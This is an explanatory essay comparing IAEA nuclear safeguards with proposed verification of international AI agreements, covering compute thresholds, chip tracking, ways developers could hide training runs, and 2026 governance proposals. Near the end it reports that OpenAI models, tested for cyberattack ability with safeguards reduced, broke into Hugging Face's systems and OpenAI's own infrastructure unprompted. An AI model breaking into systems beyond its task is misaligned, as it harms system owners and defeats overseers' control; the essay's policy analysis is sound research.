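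Spent reactor fuel is fairly easy to check. A used fuel assembly from a common type of power reactor contains 4 or 5 kg of plutonium, so two hold about one significant quantity. But each assembly is about four metres long, has a serial number and is dangerously radioactive. Inspectors can count the assemblies in a cooling pond and review camera footage for any that were removed.

Plutonium in powder or liquid form is much harder to track. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 240 kg and sends out 230 kg. It should then hold 110 kg, but inspectors measure only 107 kg:

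(100 + 240 − 230) − 107 = 3 kg unaccounted for

Those 3 kg may still be in the pipes, or they may not exist, since every measurement contains some error. Suppose the combined error has a standard deviation of 1% of the year's receipts, or 2.4 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm 5% of the time, they should set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 3.9 kg. A gap of 3 kg would not trigger it. If someone had taken 8 kg, the measured gap would exceed the alarm level about 95% of the time, so inspectors could rely on the accounts to detect a theft of that size at this plant.

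A large commercial reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, can handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With the same 1% error, the standard deviation is 80 kg, and a loss would have to reach about 263 kg (3.29 × 80), or 33 significant quantities, before inspectors could detect it from the yearly accounts with the same confidence. At such plants, inspectors therefore do the accounts much more often and install their own instruments along the production line. Even so, accounting works much better for a small number of large, identifiable objects than for a large flow of material.

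Inspectors could also meet their detection target and still be too late. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, but by its own planning estimates a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Roberts similarly concludes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that governments cannot rely on safeguards to produce a fast enough reaction. Safeguards can still make cheating riskier, because a government must expect that others will probably find out.

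### What technical cooperation pays for

Technical cooperation is the agency's main channel for development aid. Governments propose projects, usually in two-year cycles, and the agency supplies equipment, expert visits, training courses and fellowships at foreign institutions. It doesn't normally give cash. Around 150 countries and territories take part.

Most of this work has little to do with power stations. The agency trains radiotherapy staff, helps scientists trace underground water and supports plant breeders who use radiation to produce hardier crops. In Senegal it has helped officials fight the tsetse fly, which spreads a disease that kills cattle. Technicians sterilise male flies with radiation and release them in large numbers, so that most wild females mate without producing young. Davenport (2022) notes in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* that the agency's work on food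 and public health has a global impact, but that most people associate the agency with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The agency funds inspection and aid differently. Under the Statute, members share the cost of safeguards according to a fixed scale, much like their dues to the United Nations. Most technical cooperation is paid for from a separate fund, to which governments contribute voluntarily. Members agree on a target for the fund each year, but governments may pay less than their suggested shares. Developing countries have complained about this for decades.

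In the mid-2020s, the agency spent a little over €150 million a year on safeguards, out of a regular budget of roughly €400 million. The annual target for the Technical Cooperation Fund was a little under €100 million, or about €650,000 for each participating country. That is enough to equip a laboratory or train a team of regulators, but not to build a power station. Some governments give extra money for particular safeguards and technical cooperation projects.

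A country does not have to give up nuclear weapons to receive technical cooperation from the agency. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but all three are members of the agency and can take part in the programme. The agency's Statute forbids it to attach political conditions to aid that are incompatible with the Statute's provisions. In practice, a country can therefore get this aid without accepting inspection of all its nuclear activities, the part of the treaty's bargain that matters most for safety.

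### India's test of 1974

India is the standard example of peaceful nuclear aid that led to a bomb. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* traces the history. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply a 40-megawatt research reactor, known as CIRUS, and in February 1956 the United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. CIRUS was very well suited to making weapons-grade plutonium. A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day, so running CIRUS at full power for 250 days a year would produce about 10 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity. India used plutonium from CIRUS in its first nuclear explosion, in May 1974.

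The case is strong evidence against unconditional aid but weaker evidence against combining aid with inspection. Canada and the United States made their deals before the agency existed and relied on India's promise to use the CIRUS reactor peacefully. The agency never applied safeguards to it. India described the test as a peaceful explosion and maintained that it had kept its promise.

The test led the main exporting countries to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees rules for nuclear trade. The treaty had allowed them to sell to a country outside it as long as the exported material was under safeguards, even if the customer had other, uninspected sites. In 1992 the group closed most of that gap by requiring customers other than the recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Suppliers could enforce this condition far more easily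 than the agency could, because they could refuse to sell.

### Two studies that link aid with weapons

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000, to test statistically whether countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb. They were, especially if they also faced a security threat. The link held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann supplements the statistics with short case studies of India and Pakistan, and concludes that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

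In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the agency's own technical cooperation, which earlier research had left out even though it is the most widely available source of nuclear aid. They found a link between weapons programmes and aid related to the fuel cycle, the processes from uranium mining to the treatment of spent fuel. This result bears more directly on the agency than Fuhrmann's does, because it concerns the agency's own aid, which the agency is supposed to keep away from military use. But it gives little reason to worry about projects such as radiotherapy and tsetse control, which make up a much larger part of the programme today.

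Neither study shows that aid turns many countries into nuclear powers. As the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe points out, only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa gave its up. With so few cases, even a large relative effect is small in absolute terms. For example, if a country had a 1 in 500 chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year and aid doubled it, the chance would still be 1 in 250. That increase would matter a great deal in an unstable region, but it would not justify ending all nuclear cooperation.

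It is also hard to tell whether aid leads governments to seek nuclear weapons, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with reactors and enrichment. Researchers can control for wealth or hostile neighbours, but they cannot directly observe a government's secret intentions. The number of agreements is a crude measure of aid, since some agreements produce a reactor and others lead to little after they are signed.

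### The case that civil programmes hold weapons back

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb. He adds that it could also lead to one by creating a nuclear bureaucracy that wants a larger budget and more prestige, or by giving a government cover for buying sensitive equipment. But when he compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes, those with them were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries that had a weapons programme, those with nuclear energy were not significantly more likely to succeed.

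Miller's explanation is political. A civilian programme has visible reactors, known scientists and regular foreign purchases, so intelligence agencies can watch it more easily, and its main sites are usually under safeguards. A state whose programme depends on foreign fuel and parts also has more to lose from sanctions. Miller finds only preliminary support for these two mechanisms. He thinks they exist largely because governments feared from the start that nuclear energy would lead to proliferation and acted on that fear, which would mean that their response partly prevented what they feared.

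Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil cooperation may often damage a developing country's ability to build weapons. His main case is Yugoslavia under Tito, where international contacts gave nuclear scientists more independence from the state and more chances to leave. A weapons programme needs its best engineers to stay for many years, and some may prefer to work abroad. But a single country cannot show how often this happens, and India's scientists used their foreign training and equipment effectively to develop weapons.

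Other researchers focus on the type of help or on the suppliers. Matthew Kroenig replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). In his own work, he has linked proliferation to sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing. Gheorghe thinks competition between suppliers matters most. If several countries are competing to sell a reactor, each has a reason to ask the buyer fewer questions.

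Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements of every kind, including ones for training and research reactors, while Miller looked at countries that were building or running power reactors. A country can have many agreements and no power station, and a research reactor like CIRUS may be better suited to making weapons material and easier to hide than a power reactor. Miller's result doesn't prove that energy programmes are safe, because with so few nuclear states a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

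Together, the studies suggest that aid increases the risk when it brings a country closer to making weapons material, and that inspection and dependence on suppliers can offset some of that risk. There is much less evidence that aid persuades governments to give up weapons they want. The best argument for combining aid with control is probably that it gives most countries, which never wanted a bomb, a reason to accept inspections that would otherwise only burden them.

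### Iran: detection without enforcement

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and had a safeguards agreement, but it hid parts of its enrichment programme for about 18 years. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the site at Natanz in August 2002. Inspectors visited in February 2003, and environmental samples later showed particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. The agency investigated Natanz well once it knew where to look, but its own inspections had not found the site.

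Of the violations that Roberts reviews, the International Atomic Energy Agency detected only one, in North Korea. North Korea had declared that it separated plutonium once, in a very small amount, but chemical analysis in 1992 showed that it had separated plutonium several times.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions. In March 2007 the Board also used the penalty that the agency's founders had designed, suspending or restricting 22 of Iran's 55 technical cooperation projects. Iran kept enriching uranium. It had bought its first centrifuge technology on the black market, and losing some training courses mattered little to a government already willing to accept sanctions on its economy.

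Inspection worked best when Iran had a strong reason to allow it. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment to 3.67% and accept unusually close monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022.

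Even then, inspectors could measure the declared stockpile. By 13 June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing roughly 264 kg of uranium-235. That is more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would have needed to enrich it further for most weapon designs. The Board had again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and that autumn inspectors could not confirm where the enriched uranium was. The agency had provided accurate and timely information about the stockpile but had no power to reduce it, and the military response left inspectors with less information than before.

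### Syria: a finding that the Security Council ignored

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. The following April the United States told the agency that the building had been a nearly complete reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria had never declared it. By the time inspectors reached the site in June 2008, Syria had cleared away the remains and put up a new building, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria refused to let inspectors return or visit three other locations.

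The agency's inspection work and its aid work came into open conflict over this case. In November 2008, during the investigation, the Board approved technical cooperation to help Syria study where to build a nuclear power station. The United States and some of its allies had misgivings, while developing countries argued that an unproven accusation should not cost a member its aid. Both positions were reasonable. Cutting off aid on suspicion would let powerful states punish any country they accused, but helping a country plan a reactor while it obstructs an investigation into another one makes the conditions on aid look meaningless. Roberts points out more generally that the agency has to promote nuclear power, prevent military use and improve safety, with no clear rule about which comes first.

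In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. The following month the Board found Syria in non-compliance, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China, which had voted against the finding, could each veto any measure, and the Council took no action.

Inspectors did not take samples at the three other locations until 2024, about 16 years after their first visit to the bombed site, although Syria had been legally obliged to cooperate all along. Bashar al-Assad was still in power when they took the samples. In 2025 the agency reported finding more uranium particles in the samples from one of the locations. By then Assad's government had fallen, and the new Syrian authorities granted further access.

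## The 2023 proposals for an international AI agency, and what it could verify

The 2023 proposals for an international AI agency included inspection powers modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nuclear inspectors can uncover a secret weapons programme because bombs need rare materials that people can weigh and sample. AI needs no such material, so researchers have since been trying to work out what an AI agency's inspectors would measure.

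### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

OpenAI's three leaders wanted the agency to cover only superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). An international authority would oversee any project above a set threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems meet safety standards, limit how widely developers deploy them and set their security levels. The leaders hoped tracking compute and energy use would make this workable.

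They expected the agency to come about in three steps. Companies would first adopt some of its future rules voluntarily, individual countries would then put those rules into practice, and a group of states would finally create the agency. The Seoul commitments and California's SB 53 look a lot like the first two steps, but no group of states has taken the third.

The agency would concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Companies and open-source projects could build models below the threshold without licences or audits. In May 2023 that exempted everything on the market, including OpenAI's own products, because the three thought existing systems were about as risky as other internet technologies. The exemption suited OpenAI, but a narrow remit is also reasonable for anyone who wants a treaty,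 because governments can agree on it more easily than on one that also covers speech, bias and jobs.

The plan had some gaps. The authority would test systems against safety standards, but OpenAI also described making superintelligence safe as an open research question, so nobody knew what the standards should contain. The three leaders rejected a complete halt partly because it would require something like a global surveillance regime. An authority that tracks every large collection of chips would also need a fair amount of surveillance, though it could ignore small users. Although they expected superintelligence to make the whole world richer, they gave the agency no part in spreading the benefits, keeping the IAEA's inspectors but leaving out its technical cooperation.

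### Guterres's support and its limits

Three weeks later Guterres gave the idea qualified support, calling the IAEA model "very interesting", according to TRT World. He noted that only member states could create an agency, which was a real constraint because a new agency needs a founding treaty or something like it.

Guterres's priorities also differed from OpenAI's. He spent most of his prepared remarks that day on hate speech and disinformation, and warned that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing. OpenAI had wanted to keep such problems out of the agency's work.

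At the Security Council in July 2023, Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body, according to IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*. He mentioned three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets aviation standards and checks whether states apply them; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises research. Because these bodies do very different jobs, he had backed an agency without settling what it would do. The advisory body he set up that autumn did not recommend creating one.

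### Four functions, of which the IAEA covers two

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) assigned each of these jobs to a separate institution. Its eleven co-authors included Bengio, several political scientists, and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies that the institutions would oversee.

| Function | Proposed institution | Existing models | Main difficulties |
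|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Little research to summarise; political pressure |
| Rules and their enforcement | Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA safeguards, ICAO, the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering | Standards take too long; states may not join |
| Access to benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which funds vaccines; the IAEA's fuel bank | Dangerous technology may spread; access alone is not enough |
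| Joint safety research | AI Safety Project | CERN, the ITER fusion project | Companies may withhold models; researchers leave the companies' own safety teams |

The IAEA is a model for the second function and partly for the third, access. Its fuel bank holds low-enriched uranium that a member can buy if its normal supply fails, and its technical cooperation also provides access. Ho and colleagues looked to the IPCC as a model for building consensus and to CERN for joint research.

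Of the 2023 proposals, those for building scientific consensus have advanced furthest. Ho and colleagues worried that an AI commission would have too little research to draw on, compared with the 14,000 papers behind the IPCC's latest assessment. They thought a smaller, less formal panel might keep up better with AI's rapid progress. The International AI Safety Report has turned out fairly close to that, and the UN now has a scientific panel as well.

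Ho and colleagues described several ways to check whether states comply with international AI rules. The least intrusive is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO goes further and checks whether each state regulates its airlines properly, an approach that some later proposals adapt as state certification. Under the most intrusive option, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them, much as the IAEA visits reactors. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive checks.

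To persuade states to join, the organisation could make access to AI models or compute depend on membership. This conditional access would link the second function to the third. States could also refuse AI imports from countries without a certificate, as they keep out airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO's standards.

The offer only gives an agency influence if governments can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. The IAEA's uranium bank gave it little power over countries that could buy fuel from other suppliers, and governments can now download a capable Chinese model for free. An AI agency would probably have to offer compute or frontier models that are not otherwise available, but Ho and colleagues worried about spreading such models. They also doubted whether access would help much in countries without the education, infrastructure and local businesses to use it.

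### Chips in the place of uranium

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use large training runs as a stand-in for dangerous AI. A treaty would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but they consider that impossible for now because nobody understands well enough which systems are dangerous. The stand-in also lets inspectors ignore people with personal computers, who could not carry out such a run.

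A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). An agency could therefore record nearly every new AI chip at the factory. Uranium is harder to monitor in this respect, because many countries mine or enrich it.

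A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it makes the dangerous thing, which in AI is a file of model weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run a copy of it. A government that trained a forbidden model could not prove afterwards that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. Inspectors who arrive late at a nuclear site can still look for the missing plutonium, but AI inspectors would have to stop the training run before it finished.

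### A worked example with 10^26 operations

Training compute is usually a count of the individual arithmetic operations that go into a model. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations as its threshold for a frontier model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Over a long training run it might sustain 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. The run then takes:

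10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer would finish training in about 97 days with 30,000 chips, 29 days with 100,000, and more than two and a half years with 3,000, by which time the model would probably be out of date. A developer who wanted to cheat would therefore need a large site. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, which is Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, a site with 30,000 chips would draw roughly 30 megawatts.

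Hiding the run inside a larger legal site may be easier. Suppose a company declares a data centre with a million chips, and inspectors can measure how much work the chips do to within 1%. Over a year, that margin of error is 3.65 million chip-days, more than the whole forbidden run. Plutonium accounting at large reprocessing plants has the same problem. So inspectors at the biggest data centres would need to know what the chips were computing as well as how busy they were.

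### How better algorithms lower the threshold

The compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year as developers find better training methods and better data, whereas the amount of plutonium that suffices for a bomb, eight kilograms, stays the same. Estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls vary widely. In 2023, Ho and colleagues used a figure of about tenfold every two years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold every year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end, with the requirement halving every two months, but that estimate partly depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability.

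The table shows how soon a smaller site could reach a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, using the same chips and a run of 97 days.

| Operations needed | Chips | Power | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 30,000 | 30 MW | Now | Now | Now |
| 10^25 | 3,000 | 3 MW | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 10^24 | 300 | 0.3 MW | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |

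Epoch AI's best guess is that after two years, a treaty that covered only sites with 30,000 or more chips would be missing sites a hundred times smaller. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each cut would bring in more owners. Better chips would make the threshold fall faster. Negotiators also do not agree on a starting point. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set a limit on training compute, and those limits varied by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

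Small sites may catch up more slowly than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the biggest improvements help most at large scale. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's comparison, the transformer, the design behind current chatbots, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design with 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. If the pattern continues, a hidden laboratory with a few hundred chips would gain much less from new methods than a frontier company, and a cap on compute might also slow the discovery of new methods.

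That would be very good news for an agency, but no government should base a treaty on it, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, far below the scale of a frontier model.

Developers can also get around a limit on training compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally. Letting a model work for longer on each question can make it more capable with no extra training. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation and fine-tuning both need a strong model to start from, so a limit on frontier training would restrain them a little, except where someone has already released the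 weights of a strong model.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that a lasting limit would also need restrictions on research into more efficient training. Governments might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and would stop working if AI systems did the research themselves.

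### Which of the IAEA's tools carry over

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares individual tools, whereas most arguments about the nuclear analogy compare whole institutions. It takes no side on whether an AI agency should exist. The IAEA's safeguards department assesses a country using the state's own reports, the information inspectors collect, and other sources such as news reports and information from other governments. Analysts check these against each other, so a false declaration has to fit all the other evidence to go unnoticed.

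Krawec listed 24 tools that the department uses and looked for an equivalent of each in model development and in compute. For each one she asked how difficult the technology would be, whether several governments would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start. She discusses three tools in detail:

- **A database of public information (high feasibility).** The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
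- **Voluntary reporting (medium).** States can tell the IAEA more than they have to, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI companies already publish model cards, and could add incidents, the results of attempts to break their safeguards and the names of outside audits they have joined.
- **Inventory lists (low).** Nuclear sites must itemise all their material. Data centres could do the same for chips, memory and networking equipment, in confidence.

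Tools that measure nuclear material or radioactivity transfer least well to AI. For instance, environmental sampling has no AI counterpart because an ordinary chip retains no lasting trace of the models trained on it.

Krawec gives inventories a low rating because no authority exists that could demand a list of chips. Counting the chips is not difficult, and is probably easier than measuring plutonium in a pipe. Her study therefore shows what people can do without an agency, and is only a weak argument against having one. The tools that need no agency are also the easiest for a dishonest developer to evade, by publishing nothing.

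### Checking declared chips and finding hidden ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must check both that declared chips were used as their owner says and that nobody has undeclared chips, and a cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker.

For declared chips, the developer would hand over a record of the code, data and resulting model. Inspectors would rerun parts of the training on a small computer cluster that both sides trust, to check whether they got the same result. Power meters and similar sensors would measure roughly how much work the whole site had done, and the declared jobs should add up to that total. Devices on the cables between chips, or security features inside the chips, could provide separate evidence.

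Much of this equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined opponent. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work could start much sooner. How well these would work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

The same methods could check promises about sharing. If a government promises other countries access to its best model, those countries need to know that the answers they receive come from that model and not a weaker one. Baker and colleagues include this among the rules their system could verify. Verification could therefore serve development as well as safety, although OpenAI's proposal mentioned only safety.

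Hidden chips are the harder part of the problem. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for even with more tracing. A single owner with all of them could complete the 10^26 run in three days. It is very unlikely that one owner would have them all, but 3% would be enough for the 97-day run.

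Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 chips, and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These results apply to sites whose owners are not trying to hide them. If owners do try, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

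Comparing this with the table above gives a rough idea of how long inspection would work. A training run on 30,000 chips is visible today unless someone works to conceal it. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, in a year the same capability will need only 3,000 chips, which is too few for satellites to find reliably. Starting early would help a great deal, because an agency that records every new chip at the factory would have to search only for chips sold before it opened.

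### The objection that AI is software

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), written for the London think tank Chatham House, is the best-known technical case against the nuclear analogy. Nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces. AI is essentially software with uses throughout society, and open-source releases make it even harder to contain. Afina and Lewis concluded that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI.

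The research on compute answers Afina and Lewis's objection fairly well when it comes to training. They themselves accept that training can take heavy investment and supercomputers, and a building full of chips is a physical bottleneck. But they are right about models that already exist, because no inspector can recall open weights. Barnett counts the release of a dangerous model among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse.

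They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that such fears drew attention away from existing harms. The concern about existing harms still has some merit. The claim about evidence was easier to defend in June 2023 than after the Hugging Face breach, although that incident was not a catastrophe.

Afina and Lewis preferred other models, including an international body like the IPCC and staged release with audits, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines. The FDA can keep a drug off the market because American law gives it that power. A world regulator would need the same kind of treaty as an AI version of the IAEA would. National regulators in the United States and China could cover most frontier developers without a treaty, but each government would have to trust the other's regulator, so verification would still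 be a problem.

### Private companies and military users

Companies run many nuclear power stations, and their governments answer to the IAEA for them. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a government could likewise prove compliance on behalf of the AI companies in its territory. This weakens another objection from critics, that the IAEA deals with states whereas private companies lead in AI. Secrecy is a harder problem, because an inspector who copied a company's model weights could give a rival something worth billions of dollars. Much of the proposed equipment therefore has to check a model without revealing it.

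Military use raises a stronger objection. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by how enriched it is. Chips have no comparable measure, and the same model can help a hospital and an army. Barnett expects some governments to refuse to let outsiders track the chips in their military data centres. Other governments could not then be sure that nobody was training a forbidden model there.

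An agency could avoid part of this problem by applying the same limit or safety test to every large run, whatever its purpose. But that works only if inspectors can enter military sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent, since it never required the five nuclear-weapon states to open theirs. The United States and China are the two leading AI developers and major military powers, so a similar exemption would cover the projects that matter most.

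### Enforcement and the last mile

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) argues that verification alone does not stop violations, citing the Iran nuclear deal and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Iran deal weakened after the United States left it. The OPCW can launch an inspection at 12 hours' notice, and in 2021 it suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council. An AI agency that reported to the Council would face the same vetoes, including those of the United States and China.

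Wasil still thinks inspection is worthwhile, because governments need facts they can all trust before they can negotiate. Even an agreement that lasted only 10 or 30 years could give researchers time to learn how to control more advanced systems.

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote both Ho and colleagues' study and Baker and colleagues', likes the idea of an AI agency but accepts much of this criticism. Bombs were falling on Iran when he wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, although hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings there. He describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres, but would struggle with the thousand largest, or with a company that quietly switched off an important safety feature. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy, whereas a dangerous change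 to an AI system might take hours or even minutes. Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors could help inspectors keep up, but nobody knows yet for which risks this would work.

Control of the chip supply might give an AI agency a stronger penalty than the IAEA has. If the few companies that make advanced chips refused to sell to a country that broke the rules, that country would fall behind as its existing chips aged. Some proposed chips would also stop working without a renewed licence. Baker and colleagues warn that tools like these concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve their use. The threat would be serious for a country that imports all its chips, but much weaker for the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips, and for China, which is building its own chip industry.

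## The 2026 proposals for an international AI body

### Escaped agents and calls for a slower pace

In 2026, politicians and company heads again took up the idea of an international body, mainly because AI agents had broken into real systems. Researchers still had not solved the problems of verification and enforcement. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives OpenAI's account of the July breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and it had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

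The damage happened during a test, so a rule for such cases has to cover what companies do inside their own laboratories. That probably explains why nearly every 2026 proposal includes incident reporting, which OpenAI's 2023 plan barely mentioned.

A second worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of developing their successors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" about it. Several company heads, including Altman, asked for a coordinated slowdown, according to The Standard's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). OpenAI prefers the word "pacing", by which it means keeping research on controlling AI ahead of what AI can do, rather than developing AI at a fixed speed. It has also said it will support international standards for when development should slow or stop.

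These companies have mixed motives, because if everyone slows down, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) reports that when Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, Chinese state media described it as a disguised attempt to contain China. But Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. If its leaders believed that argument, asking governments to coordinate was the obvious next step.

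### OpenAI's US-led forum

In New Delhi in February, Altman repeated his call for an international AI body like the IAEA. Over the next seven months, OpenAI turned this into a much milder proposal.

In May Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told reporters in Washington that the United States could use its lead in AI to build a global governance body. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), the body might resemble the IAEA and could include China. Lehane thought that AI went beyond the usual trade disputes between the two countries.

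In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Altman described a US-led forum that would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others to set standards and analyse the capabilities and risks of AI. The forum would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). This conditional access fills a gap in OpenAI's 2023 plan, which offered nothing to the countries that joined.

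The offer looked more valuable after an American directive led Anthropic to switch off two of its models in June. A government that relies on American AI might well prefer membership rules to sudden US decisions. But in a US-led forum, the United States would presumably decide when a member had broken the rules, and countries that disliked the terms could still download a Chinese model.

Two weeks later Lehane argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that a US national standard could become the basis of a global one. California, New York and Illinois had already advanced similar safety legislation, and the federal government was building towards a national standard.

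OpenAI published its most detailed proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September. It suggests starting from the AI safety institutes of ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation would coordinate the work together with national industry bodies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects for the standards:

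- how much of the research inside an AI company the AI does by itself, and how quickly this is leading to self-improvement
- how people oversee automated research, and which processes should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

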